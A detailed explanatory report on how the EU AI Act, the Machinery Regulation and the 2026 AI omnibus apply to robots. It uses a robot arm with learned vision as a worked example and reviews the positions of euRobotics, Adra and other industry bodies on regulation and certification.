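# euRobotics and the EU's rules for robots: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

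## How do the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply to a robot?

euRobotics is a Brussels association of about 250 companies, universities and research institutes that work on robots in Europe. Its founders set it up in 2012 to strengthen European robotics research and to help turn that research into products, and it represents the field in dealings with the European Commission, the EU's executive. People easily confuse it with EUnited Robotics, a manufacturers' association whose parent body, EUnited, takes part in the Commission's expert group on machinery. The two are separate organisations with different members.

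Two EU laws matter most when one of those members sells a robot. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets duties to match. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines of every kind and replaces a directive from 2006. In July 2026 the EU changed how the two laws fit together, so much of what lawyers and trade bodies wrote before then describes duties that, in their original form, will never apply to most robots. This section starts with the older arrangement because the new one keeps its sorting rule.

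### The product route to high-risk status

The AI Act bans some AI systems and places its heaviest duties on others, which it calls high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or policing, and Annex III of the Act lists those uses. Robots mostly enter this class through Article 6(1), which concerns products and sets two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. Second, that product must need third-party assessment before sale.

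The second condition depends on how the EU checks products. Before selling a machine, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the legal requirements. Makers can often do this themselves (self-assessment). For some products, the law requires third-party assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

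Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws, but apply to products under Section B laws, such as aircraft, only once the EU writes them into the sector's own law. Lawmakers argued over this difference in 2026. The Act as first enacted listed machinery first in Section A.

Those duties fall mainly on the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation and give users proper instructions. It must design the system to keep logs automatically, allow human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also run a quality management system, retain the logs, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

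### Which machines need a notified body

The maker of an ordinary industrial robot can assess it against the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements and sign the declaration of conformity without involving a notified body. The exceptions are listed in Annex I of that regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. For machinery in Part A, the maker must always involve a notified body. For Part B, Commission officials explained in April 2026 that the maker may self-assess only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the maker applies them in full (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a product that follows them is presumed to conform with the law.

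Machinery Part A lists some conventional machinery, such as vehicle servicing lifts, and has two entries about machine learning. Item 5 covers separately sold "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2025). Item 6 covers machinery with systems of the same kind built in.

For either item, the notified body can examine the design and certify it, audit the maker's full quality system, or verify a single unit. For item 6, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the third-party assessment to the embedded learning system, so the maker can still assess the rest of the machine alone.

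Under the original AI Act, this listing also brought in the full high-risk regime, because items 5 and 6 make a notified body compulsory and so satisfied the second condition of Article 6(1). Commission officials told the machinery expert group in April 2025 that AI elements under both items count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). One could object to including item 6, since the condition is that the *product* needs third-party assessment, and here only a part of it does.

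### One robot arm, two uses of learning

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI to which both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could apply. A robot arm that works next to people without a fence might use such a system. A camera feeds a neural network trained to recognise human bodies. When the network detects someone within a set distance, the controller slows the arm, and it stops the arm if the person comes closer.

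The network performs a safety function, because the arm may hit a person at full speed if the network fails to detect them. If the network also counts as self-evolving, item 6 applies because the maker has built it into the arm, and a notified body must assess it. (If the maker sold it separately to other robot firms, item 5 would apply.) Both conditions of Article 6(1) then hold, because the network is a safety component of a machine and the machinery law requires third-party assessment. Under the original AI Act, the maker would then have had every duty on the list above.

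The robot would not necessarily have needed two notified bodies. Ireland raised this at the April 2025 meeting and got no firm answer. According to a sheet from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, which the expert group endorsed that November, a machinery body covering items 5 and 6 could also check the AI Act's requirements. It would have to meet some of the Act's standards for notified bodies, but would not have to become a full AI Act notified body.

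If the same arm uses learning only to choose how to grip parts in a bin, and a conventional laser scanner protects people, the learned part ensures no safety function, so neither item 5 nor item 6 covers it. The maker self-assesses the arm, so the second condition of Article 6(1) is not met and the high-risk duties don't apply. This seems to be so even where a bad grip could hurt someone, for example by dropping a casting that breaks a person's foot. The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people, so the gripping system might meet the first condition. But both conditions have to hold, and nothing in the machinery law would require a notified body for a gripping system. The maker has to deal with dropped loads in the machine's ordinary risk assessment.

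Much therefore depends on which part of the robot the maker relies on for safety. In an arm with both systems, the scanner might guarantee the stop, while the learned vision only slows the arm earlier so that it stops less often. The learned vision then improves output, and a fault in it slows the work. Makers who want to avoid a notified body have a reason to design robots this way, and many may already be doing so for engineering reasons. At the April 2025 meeting, the representative of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, said that few machines appear to use AI-based safety systems.

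### A model frozen after training

The example assumed that the vision network is self-evolving, which is open to doubt. Its maker trains it and fixes its parameters before shipping it, and they do not change in operation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, estimates that only a small subset of AI applications keep updating their models in operation. Items 5 and 6 therefore cover almost nothing if "self-evolving" means learning in operation, but they cover nearly every learned safety function if it includes any system whose behaviour comes from training.

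CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, argued in the expert group for the narrow reading, in which "self-evolving behaviour" covers only AI that continues to learn after entering service. It said lawmakers would have written "AI" if they had meant AI in general. The Commission's officials replied that two laws need not use the same terms, and that the concept was in the Machinery Regulation precisely to deal with AI-based software, which the old directive did not cover. CEMA called it nonsense that even the most basic deterministic system would then need an outside check whenever it performed a safety function, but it accepted such checks for machine-learning systems that make unpredictable decisions. The two sides came closer on this point. The Commission confirmed that what matters is whether the machine's action or reaction is predictable, and that an unpredictable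 one should count as an AI-powered safety feature.

How this test applies to the frozen network depends on what is meant by predictable. The same image always produces the same output, but the network's maker cannot work out in advance how it will respond to every combination of lighting, clothing and posture in a factory. The officials probably meant predictability in this second sense, since they were replying to a remark about machine learning and unpredictable decisions. If so, the frozen vision system falls under item 6 and a simple hand-written rule does not. The minutes do not mention frozen models, so this is an inference.

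Intertek reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Under its "capability-based" reading, a system that learned before deployment still has self-evolving behaviour if its designers gave it the capacity to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. This reading is possible, but it stretches the meaning of "evolving", and Intertek stands to gain from it because it sells certification.

None of this is binding, and Commission officials told the same meeting that binding interpretation is a matter for the EU's Court of Justice. They are preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, also non-binding, and one of its working groups deals with AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a firm that sells compliance software, reported on 11 November 2026 that four chapters of the Commission's guide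 were out, on topics such as vibration and cybersecurity, and that the drafting group had not yet fully approved the AI text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May, before the law changed. Robot makers preparing for January 2027 therefore have little guidance beyond the minutes of the meeting.

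The dispute matters less for vision systems sold separately than for those built into a robot arm. Part B of the machinery list includes protective devices that detect the presence of people. A frozen vision system sold separately for that purpose would fall under Part B even if CEMA is right, and could avoid needing a notified body only if harmonised standards covered it completely. EUnited asked in April 2025 whether makers would get an exemption where the standards were late, and the Commission answered that the law does not allow one. Standards for learned safety functions are still missing, so for now the separate product probably needs a notified body on either reading. Whether a system built into an arm needs one depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

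### What the AI omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package, the AI omnibus, to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. It is now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. The new law deletes the first entry of Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B as point 21. Manufacturers had campaigned for this change, and trade unions had opposed it.

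Under the rewritten Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to a system that is high-risk under Article 6(1) and belongs to a Section B product. These are Article 6(1) itself, a new article on real-world testing, and some amending and closing articles. The Act's other duties, such as those on risk management, data and logging, no longer apply directly to a robot maker. The system is still classified as high-risk, and the omnibus gives that classification a new use.

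An addition to Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (secondary laws it writes under powers from Parliament and the Council) that add health and safety requirements for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Their level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's. The Commission holds this power for five years from 27 July 2026, renewable by default. Parliament or the Council can block any delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months.

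The European Union has moved most of the maker's duties to another law, but it seems to have dropped the duties that Article 26 of the AI Act puts on the deployer, here the factory that runs the robot. These include an employer's duty to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26 is not among the provisions that still apply to Section B products, nor among those that the delegated acts must reflect. The Commission might include similar duties in those acts, but the Machinery Regulation is mostly about the people who make and sell machines.

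The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the recitals leave it to the provider to determine that purpose. Systems that serve solely for convenience, automation, performance or quality control, in respects unrelated to safety, do not qualify. Systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still count, however the provider describes them. For the arm with a scanner and a learned vision system, the narrower definition supports the view that the vision system is not a safety component as long as the scanner alone keeps people safe.

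Two further changes affect robots. Member states may now let makers test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, under a national framework and a testing plan agreed with the authorities. But the Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new products under adapted rules, will apply to machinery only to the extent that the EU has written the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

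The move covers only machinery law. A surgical robot is a medical device, and the medical devices regulation stays in Section A, so the AI Act's duties can still apply directly to AI in such a robot. The same is true of AI in a robot toy.

### Dates, and the arm under the new rules

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. The original text said 14 January, but a corrigendum corrected this within days of publication, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. In September 2025, industry bodies issued a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. According to IBF Solutions, they wanted a delay of at least 24 months for the AI provisions. In April 2026 the Commission told the expert group that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions, and the omnibus does not delay the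 AI provisions either. The omnibus amends three articles of the Machinery Regulation but does not change the starting date or Machinery Part A. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the omnibus gives the same starting date.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B; the Commission gains its power to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |
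| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive, and items 5 and 6 begin to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for the sensitive uses in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 6(1) and the direct duties begin for Section A products; latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

If the Commission's apparent reading of "self-evolving" is correct, then from 20 January 2027 a notified body must assess the learned vision system that slows the arm near people, just as it would have without the omnibus. The assessment will use the Machinery Regulation's current requirements. The maker can arrange it early, but a certificate issued before that date cannot be used until then, and its five years run from the day of issue.

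The new AI requirements must be in place by 2 August 2028, and the vision system will have to meet them as part of the same machinery assessment. The maker will then have duties close to those in the AI Act, but in one law instead of two. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a system that follows the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the new machinery requirements. The notified bodies' sheet on who may check what is based on an article of the AI Act that no longer applies to machinery.

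Almost nothing changes for the arm that uses learning only to choose a grip. Its maker self-assesses in 2027 and can continue to do so in 2028, because the new requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The AI Act's other requirements for that system are light, such as a general duty to support AI literacy among staff.

The omnibus has left the most uncertainty about frozen models. If CEMA is right about "self-evolving", a frozen vision system built into the arm needs no notified body. The system then doesn't meet the second condition of Article 6(1), and the 2028 requirements don't apply to it either, although a person it missed would be in the same danger as one missed by a self-evolving system.

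## What has euRobotics itself said about regulating robots?

euRobotics does not appear to have taken a public position on what "self-evolving behaviour" means, or on any other clause of the two laws. It writes mainly about investment, skills and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, and it deals with regulation a few sentences at a time. Its 2024 strategy criticises the AI Act in an appendix. Neither that strategy nor the two policy statements that followed it mention the Machinery Regulation by name.

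### Early statements, 2017 to 2023

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution with proposals on the use of robots. Röhricht (2017), in *Ethical, legal and socio-economic topics in Europe*, reports that euRobotics and Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, set out concerns about the resolution. The euRobotics topic group (a working group of members) on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues also published a position paper that year. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* describes the Machinery Regulation as partly a response to the same resolution. The paper calls this response limited and conservative because Parliament had also been thinking of robots in public spaces, hospitals and care homes.

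euRobotics' president at the time, Bernd Liepert, gave a talk in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed both laws. In the slides, Liepert (2021), in *Robotics in Europe*, placed regulatory sandboxes and European safety standards on the path from a working robot to the market. He also listed regulation and compliance among the risks that keep inventions from reaching buyers, next to finance and skills. His last wish for the decade was "Regulation for a new age", which he left undefined.

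euRobotics' *Year of AI Act* (2023) opens by saying that all new technological developments require rules for use, and adds that the AI Act affects roboticists to the extent that their robots use AI. The article takes no side on the Act, and ends by asking members to email their opinions or comment on LinkedIn. It says that Parliament had adopted the Act that June, but Parliament had only settled its position for negotiations that ran until December, so members still had time to influence the text.

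### The 2024 strategy

euRobotics' *A Unified Vision for European Robotics* (2024) is the association's fullest account of what it wants from policymakers. None of its nine recommendations is devoted to regulation. The ninth, on public acceptance of robots, includes a wish for "acceptable regulation that both protects citizens and promotes innovation", and the seventh counts knowing how to apply regulation among the skills that the workforce needs.

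The first recommendation, which is mostly about attention and money, is to treat robotics and AI as parallel policy objectives. euRobotics argues that a robot takes 10 to 15 years to get from an idea to the market, several times longer than software, and that investors used to quick returns from AI are badly suited to it. The long development time also matters for regulation, although euRobotics does not make this connection. If researchers started work on a robot when the Commission proposed the AI Act, it would reach the market in the 2030s, and the EU has already rewritten the Act's rules for machinery once since then.

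In the main text, euRobotics makes one specific complaint about existing rules, that they are often "aligned with human rather than robot work practice". It gives no example, but one would be a rule that a qualified person must inspect a bridge from within arm's reach, which a drone could not satisfy however good its pictures were. If euRobotics means rules like this, changing the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation would not help much, because those laws mostly set requirements for how makers build and assess machines. Rules about how people do a job usually belong to workplace or sector law.

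In an appendix on infrastructure, euRobotics makes the same complaint about test sites, such as roads, pipe networks and replica hospitals. It expects experiments there to conflict with existing regulation in some way. It asks for special exemptions where a robot operates under rules designed to protect human operators, and for regulation that protects the people in and around the site. The omnibus has since met part of this request by letting member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, but it does not change the rules designed for human operators.

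euRobotics goes furthest in the appendix on robotics and AI, where it notes that robots "often have to work between these regulatory environments", meaning general rules on robots and the rules of particular sectors. Surgical robots are an example, though not one the association uses. The law firm Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) argues that the omnibus has left their position unresolved, because it is unclear where AI in machinery ends and AI in medical devices begins.

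euRobotics then turns to the AI Act. It first gives the Act credit for going beyond safety to human autonomy and transparency, and for setting a higher standard than other regions have. But it sees "a clear danger" that the effort to make robots both reliable and ethical will inhibit innovation. Companies, it reports, already avoid developing robots in Europe because of strict regulations. It adds that many of the Act's terms remain undefined, and that the uncertainty slows development considerably "without any obvious gain".

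The claim about companies leaving is hard to assess because euRobotics names no firm and gives no figures. When euRobotics published the strategy in December 2024, the Act had been in force for four months and its high-risk duties did not yet apply to any robot. Firms may have been reacting to duties they expected, or to other laws. The complaint about uncertainty has better support, since Commission officials and CEMA, the farm machinery makers' association, were still arguing about the meaning of "self-evolving" after the strategy came out.

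euRobotics' *Quote unquote reactions to our new robotics strategy* (2025) collects comments from five senior members. They write about dexterity, long-term research funding, field robots and competition from other regions, but none of them mentions regulation. The association picked the quotations, so they are weak evidence of what its 250 or so members think.

### The Tallinn and Vienna Statements

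The board of euRobotics issued the Tallinn Statement in December 2025, a few weeks after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. The statement is about sovereignty and supply chains and does not discuss product law. The board argues that investment has shifted away from robotics, that foreign buyers have acquired major European robot firms, and that Europe trails the United States and China by decades in fields such as defence and deep-sea exploration.

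euRobotics' *Vienna Statement* (2026) is more relevant. The association released it on 2 June, during a large robotics conference in the city. According to euRobotics' *Vienna Statement urges recognition of essential role of robotics* (2026), it followed several weeks of discussion among the board and several topic groups, and so reflects a broad consensus in the community. The Official Journal published the omnibus seven weeks later, but the statement refers neither to the omnibus nor to the two laws it amends.

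Its message to policymakers is that regulation must be "risk-proportionate" and "domain-aware", and that the people who make and use robots should have a say in it. euRobotics does not define the two terms. The first presumably means that duties should grow with the danger, and the second that a robot on a farm may need different rules from one in a hospital. Few people would object, since the Commission has always presented the AI Act as risk-based, and supporters of the original Act could agree with this message as easily as supporters of the omnibus. The request for domain-aware rules is slightly at odds with the 2024 complaint about robots caught between regimes, because more rules for particular sectors would create more boundaries where that could happen.

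The statement also lists measures that would make experiments less risky for roboticists, especially small firms: insurance frameworks, regulatory sandboxes, tax credits for first adopters, and streamlined liability rules. Liepert had already mentioned sandboxes in 2021. The omnibus limits how far the Act's sandbox rules apply to machinery, so the request for sandboxes has been only partly met.

It is less clear what euRobotics wants on liability. "Streamlined" could mean fewer overlapping rules, or it could mean less liability for makers, which would be worse for an injured worker. EU law is moving towards more liability for makers. The revised Product Liability Directive applies from December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Sidley warns that an AI component of a surgical robot may then itself be the subject of a strict liability claim, even if the maker has complied with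 the AI Act.

### The argument that AI is only one component

In the Vienna Statement, euRobotics complains that public debate conflates AI with robotics. It writes that AI is "only one element of a robotic system", along with mechanics, actuators, sensors, control, safety engineering, energy management and human interaction. It says that if Europe is precise about the distinction, it can "invest wisely and regulate effectively".

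The idea is older than the statement. One of Liepert's slides, titled "It's not only Software", pointed out that AI can play Go at world-class level while robots cannot play with bricks the way a three-year-old can. Liepert concluded only that robots embody AI and need to interact naturally. The 2024 strategy repeats the comparison and argues that robotics and AI develop differently and need different support. The Vienna Statement asks for investment in robotics that is distinct from AI funding. Neither document says much about what the idea implies for regulation, so the following analysis of its implications is not euRobotics' own view.

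The danger a robot poses depends on its weight, its speed, the tool it holds and where it works. The same learned vision system might slow a light arm that could bruise someone or a heavy arm that could kill, and a regulator who looked only at the vision system would miss the difference. On this view, rules should address the whole machine and its use, and using AI should not by itself put a robot in a stricter class.

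EU law is already consistent with much of this. The arm that uses machine learning only to choose a grip contains AI but is not classed as high-risk. The omnibus went further in the same direction by making the Machinery Regulation what EUROGIP calls the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

If lawmakers applied the argument when classifying machines, some makers would gain and others would lose. Items 5 and 6 of Machinery Part A apply however severe the injury a machine could cause, so the makers of the light arm and the heavy arm both need a notified body. A rule based on the whole machine might let the light arm's maker self-assess, but it would also give regulators a reason to re-examine the gripping system, which can injure people too.

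It would also be a poor basis for narrowing the definition of a safety component. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* warns that further narrowing could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. Anyone who judges a machine by the harm the whole machine can do would surely want AI-supported braking to stay in that class.

The argument does not settle whether a learned safety function needs a separate check. A laser scanner is also only one component of a robot, yet it falls under a heading of the Machinery Regulation that singles out protective devices for special treatment. The answer depends on whether tests of the whole machine would reveal faults in the learned part, and there is reason to doubt that they would.

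In its 2024 strategy, euRobotics puts the failure rates that robots need in hazardous work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A maker would need about 30,000 approaches without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that a vision system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people who approach a robot arm. Those approaches would have to represent the lighting, clothing and postures that the robot will meet in use. Few makers could stage that many with a finished robot. They would more likely test the network separately on recorded images, and then test the arm's response to its signals. So some separate testing of the learned part seems unavoidable in practice, whatever the law requires. This doesn't settle whether the maker or an outside body should do that testing, and neither does the component argument.

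Two passages in the strategy suggest the same view. euRobotics writes that robots need physical trustworthiness "in addition to the trustworthiness of AI", so the whole-machine requirement does not replace the one for AI. It also insists that robots that learn must keep obeying safety regulations even as their behaviour changes, and that "we need to provide performance and safety guarantees while learning". Such guarantees would be hard to give without examining the learning system itself. The association does not connect either passage to notified bodies or to items 5 and 6.

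### Consultations and the Barcelona declaration

The Commission has asked for views on these rules many times, but web searches found no euRobotics response to its 2020 White Paper on AI, its 2021 proposals for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, its 2025 consultation on high-risk systems, or the AI omnibus. These searches can miss filings in the Commission's "Have your say" portal, so euRobotics may have responded without publicising it.

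Other bodies, whose names are easy to confuse with euRobotics, did respond. BDVA/DAIRO, whose full name at the time was Data, AI and Robotics, welcomed the proposal in its *Response to the European Commission’s proposal for AI Regulation* (2021) and asked for a balance between regulation and innovation. Other robotics bodies, including EUnited Robotics, separately called for changes to both 2021 proposals, as Robotics and Automation News reported in *Proposed new European laws will cause ‘severe damage’ to industry*.

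euRobotics does have people who could write such responses. euRobotics' *ELSE Topic Group* introduces its current group on ethics, law and socio-economics, which brings together lawyers, ethicists, economists and engineers. The page takes no position on either law, and it is out of date. It still calls the AI Act a proposal, and it mentions the adoption of a directive on AI liability that the EU never adopted. In October 2025 euRobotics promised to study and comment on the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up the use of AI in industry, but that is not a product safety law.

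euRobotics also did not sign the International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) *Barcelona Declaration on Robotics and Automation 2026* (2026), the most prominent joint statement by robotics bodies that year. Its four signatories are the IFR, the American association A3, the robotics arm of the German engineering association VDMA, and Spain's AER Automation. They signed it in June, the same month as the Vienna Statement, and left it open for others to join.

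The eighth of the IFR declaration's ten priorities calls for regulation that is "lean and proportionate, supported by sandboxes", and for rules on collaborative and AI-powered robots to be updated to enable innovation. This is close to what euRobotics asks for. The two documents may conflict on the ninth priority, which asks governments to back international standards and avoid regional variants, which the declaration says raise costs and slow adoption. euRobotics wants standards and market access rules to reflect European values, and it counts sovereignty among them. A standard could satisfy both if Europeans wrote their priorities into the international version. If they failed to, the declaration's signatories would presumably accept the international text, while euRobotics would have grounds to ask for a European one.

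## What does euRobotics ask for through Adra?

The most detailed proposals on regulation connected to euRobotics come from Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, which euRobotics founded with four other organisations. Adra wants public test sites to help robot makers comply with the AI Act and does not ask the EU to exempt robots from it. Its members work on data and AI as well as robotics, so its proposals are only indirect evidence of what euRobotics wants.

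### How Adra came about

In December 2018 the Commission called for an industry-led partnership on AI and looked to euRobotics and the Big Data Value Association (BDVA) to start it. BDVA represents companies and researchers working with data. Each association already had its own research partnership with the Commission. They set out their plans the following March in their *Joint Vision Paper for an Artificial Intelligence Public Private Partnership* (2019).

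The paper is mostly about investment, skills and the uptake of AI, but BDVA and euRobotics also wanted the partnership to "guide regulation and standards". The partnership would express a European view on regulation and certification, and build trust in AI through validation and certification. The two associations also wanted places where small firms could quickly test AI products before selling them, which is close to what Adra later proposed. The boards of both associations contributed to the paper, so it gives euRobotics' own position, but it predates the Commission's proposals for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation by two years.

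Three AI research organisations, CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI, were also founders of Adra. Adra is the private side of a public-private partnership with the Commission that runs from 2021 to 2030.

This role gives Adra a formal way to present its views on research priorities. It publishes a research agenda with recommendations for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and some of the programme's calls for proposals implement the partnership's plans. Applicants to one robotics call, described in Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2026-05-DIGITAL-EMERGING-03* (2026), are all expected to set aside work for coordinating with Adra. This focus on research probably suits euRobotics, since 62% of its members in 2019 were research organisations, 19% small or medium-sized firms and 13% large firms.

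Adra has no such role when Parliament and the Council amend a bill, and is then one association among many. The slides for Adra's *Accelerating European AI, Data, and Robotics sovereignty and competitiveness* (2025) still offer members a chance to shape legislation as well as research plans. They also call for AI Act standards consistent with sector-specific rules and standards. Such standards would reduce friction between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation while leaving both in force.

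### Compliance through testing

Adra's main proposals on regulation are in *AI-powered robotics*, a strategy published in May 2025. Nearly thirty people from research institutes and companies such as ABB, Bosch and Comau edited it. The strategy lists none of them as a representative of euRobotics, though some of their employers may be members.

Adra complains that national rules vary and that companies struggle to find out which apply to them. It adds that the EU has had trouble setting up accreditation and auditing for AI, and that rigid or premature rules can stifle early experiments. It proposes "compliance-through-testing", in which a maker works on compliance while still testing the robot, and regulators learn from the same tests.

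Adra wants regulatory sandboxes in sectors such as healthcare, manufacturing and agriculture, and suggests building on national schemes like Spain's. A small firm developing a robot arm with a learned vision system that slows it near people could first try the arm in a sandbox.

The firm could also take the arm to a Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF), an EU-funded site where companies try out AI and robots in realistic conditions. There are TEFs for manufacturing, farming and food, health, and cities. The manufacturing TEF, AI-MATTERS, helps companies validate AI and robots in real industrial settings, according to CoordinaTEF's *AI-MATTERS at the AI, Data and Robotics Forum 2026 in Porto* (2026). Adra would require TEFs to assess whether products are ready for regulation and to offer "pre-certification services". Adra does not define pre-certification, but the term presumably means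 a trial run of the official assessment that shows the firm what would fail.

Adra wants TEFs to have direct links to EU-level regulators, including safety agencies, data protection authorities and standards bodies, so that the facilities can pass on what they learn. For example, if several vision systems failed to detect crouching people, a standards body could add a test for that. Adra also wants publicly funded technology projects, at €20 million to €50 million each, to produce detailed recommendations for regulation and standards.

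The last and vaguest element of the proposal is a "compliance maturity model", which would allow "progressive adoption based on risk and deployment stage". As a checklist for prototypes, it would be harmless and probably useful. But if it let firms sell robots that met only some of the requirements, it would conflict with both laws, which require a product to meet all applicable requirements before sale. Adra probably means the checklist, since it also asks the EU to promote compliance with the AI Act and to support robots that can pass certification.

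In the strategy, Adra asks the EU to strengthen its unified framework for AI and robotics and to make approval faster, without asking for lower safety requirements. The AI omnibus later took a different approach by moving machinery to Section B.

Adra writes that the limitations of today's generative AI would make robots "unreliable and dangerous" in the sectors it cares about. It recommends combining learned systems with conventional planning and control, and adding software that detects when a robot has met conditions it wasn't designed for. The arm whose laser scanner guarantees the stop, while learned vision only slows it earlier, is a simple example of this combination. The design Adra recommends for safety may therefore also let some makers avoid using a notified body.

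Adra has also released a policy paper and technology roadmap on generative AI and robotics. In the announcement, Adra names safety, explainability and cybersecurity as problems to solve, but the main recommendations it lists are about infrastructure, mechatronics and open-source technology.

### What pre-certification could replace

A TEF's report would have no legal force of its own. If the arm's vision system counts as self-evolving, its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, and a test site can't issue one just because it is a TEF. The notified body might accept some of the TEF's measurements instead of repeating them. EU product law generally allows notified bodies to subcontract specific tasks if the subcontractor meets the same requirements and the client agrees. The notified body remains responsible for the result.

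Even so, the saving could be large. Few small firms could make the large set of recordings alone, but a TEF could make it and use it to test many vision systems, as long as it kept the recordings from makers who might train on them.

Pre-certification would be simpler for the arm that uses learning only for its grip, because the maker assesses this arm itself and could put the TEF's report in the technical file. The report would be good evidence, but it would not give the arm the presumption of conformity that comes from following harmonised standards.

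This limit matters most for a machine-learning people-detector that is sold separately and falls under Part B of the machinery list, because a good test result can't replace the missing standards. Adra's proposed link between TEFs and standards bodies might help the next maker by getting those standards written sooner.

Some TEFs could seek designation as notified bodies, but notified bodies have to be independent of the products they assess, and EU law restricts the consultancy they may offer. A TEF that had helped a firm repair its vision system would be badly placed to certify that system. Adra has not settled whether TEFs should only run experiments or also certify. Its *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026) lists this as a question for the coming years.

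### Who would pay

In its strategy, Adra asks for support to reduce the certification effort of small firms, but the one fund it proposes for pre-certification would reach only some of them. This "Post-Challenge Transition Fund" would support projects for two to three years and also cover integration and commercialisation. It is meant for projects that come out of the publicly funded technology programmes and competitions proposed elsewhere in the strategy, so a firm that developed a robot arm with its own money would apparently get nothing from it.

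That firm would depend on what the TEF charged. Heintz and colleagues say a key challenge is finding a sustainable business model for TEFs while keeping access open. If public funding fell, the TEFs would have to charge more or do less.

The maker would still have to pay the notified body. In ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, business associations campaigning for lighter rules put the cost of external certification under the AI Act at more than €200,000, citing a 2025 paper from the German AI Association. The figure is not specific to robots. If the bill is anywhere near that size, a rehearsal that prevents one failed assessment could be worth paying for. But if the notified body then repeats the rehearsal in full, it would mostly add to the cost, whether the firm or the taxpayer paid for it.

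### Certifying a system that changes

Heintz and colleagues devote one of the agenda's six research priorities to tools for compliance. They say firms need help with, among other things, how the AI Act interacts with the Machinery Regulation and the medical devices regulation. Their main complaint is that EU product law assumes a stable design that a maker can test once before sale. An AI system that adapts may soon operate outside the limits of that design, so its performance may fall and it may need costly re-certification.

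They propose "incremental and evolutionary qualification", with highly automated testing that continues after sale. They would also write legal requirements into a formal model, so software could recheck a product whenever the product or the law changed.

The problem also affects frozen models, because makers retrain them. Suppose the arm's maker retrains its vision network to recognise people in rain gear. The new version may be worse at recognising people in white overalls, so for safety the maker needs to repeat the old tests as well as test the change. Automation could make repeating them cheap, and most of the saving would probably come from automation rather than from testing less.

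BDVA raised the same problem in August 2021, when it responded to the proposed AI Act under the name BDVA/DAIRO. The response was BDVA's alone and drew on workshops attended by almost 150 of its members.

Under the proposal, a high-risk system needed a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification. BDVA/DAIRO argued that this would burden small firms in particular and suggested certifying the maker's development process instead. Machinery law already offers a similar option, an audit of the maker's full quality system. A good process lowers the chance that retraining produces a bad network, but the network still needs testing.

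BDVA/DAIRO supported the risk-based approach but thought the risk classes were too coarse. It wanted finer classes that companies could use to assess their own products, and standard measures of risk like those used in finance. It also thought the definition of AI was so broad that it might cover simple search and sorting algorithms.

Two of BDVA/DAIRO's points bear directly on robots. It asked whether each AI component in a larger system would have to conform separately, or only the system as a whole, and whether a component bought from another manufacturer would need its own certificate. Items 5 and 6 of Machinery Part A have since partly answered this. It also welcomed the link to the proposed Machinery Regulation, and said the EU should be able to make exceptions for particular sectors in an annex that it would review regularly. That proposal is closer to how the EU later treated machinery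 than anything in Adra's strategy, but BDVA/DAIRO did not name machinery as a sector that needed an exception.

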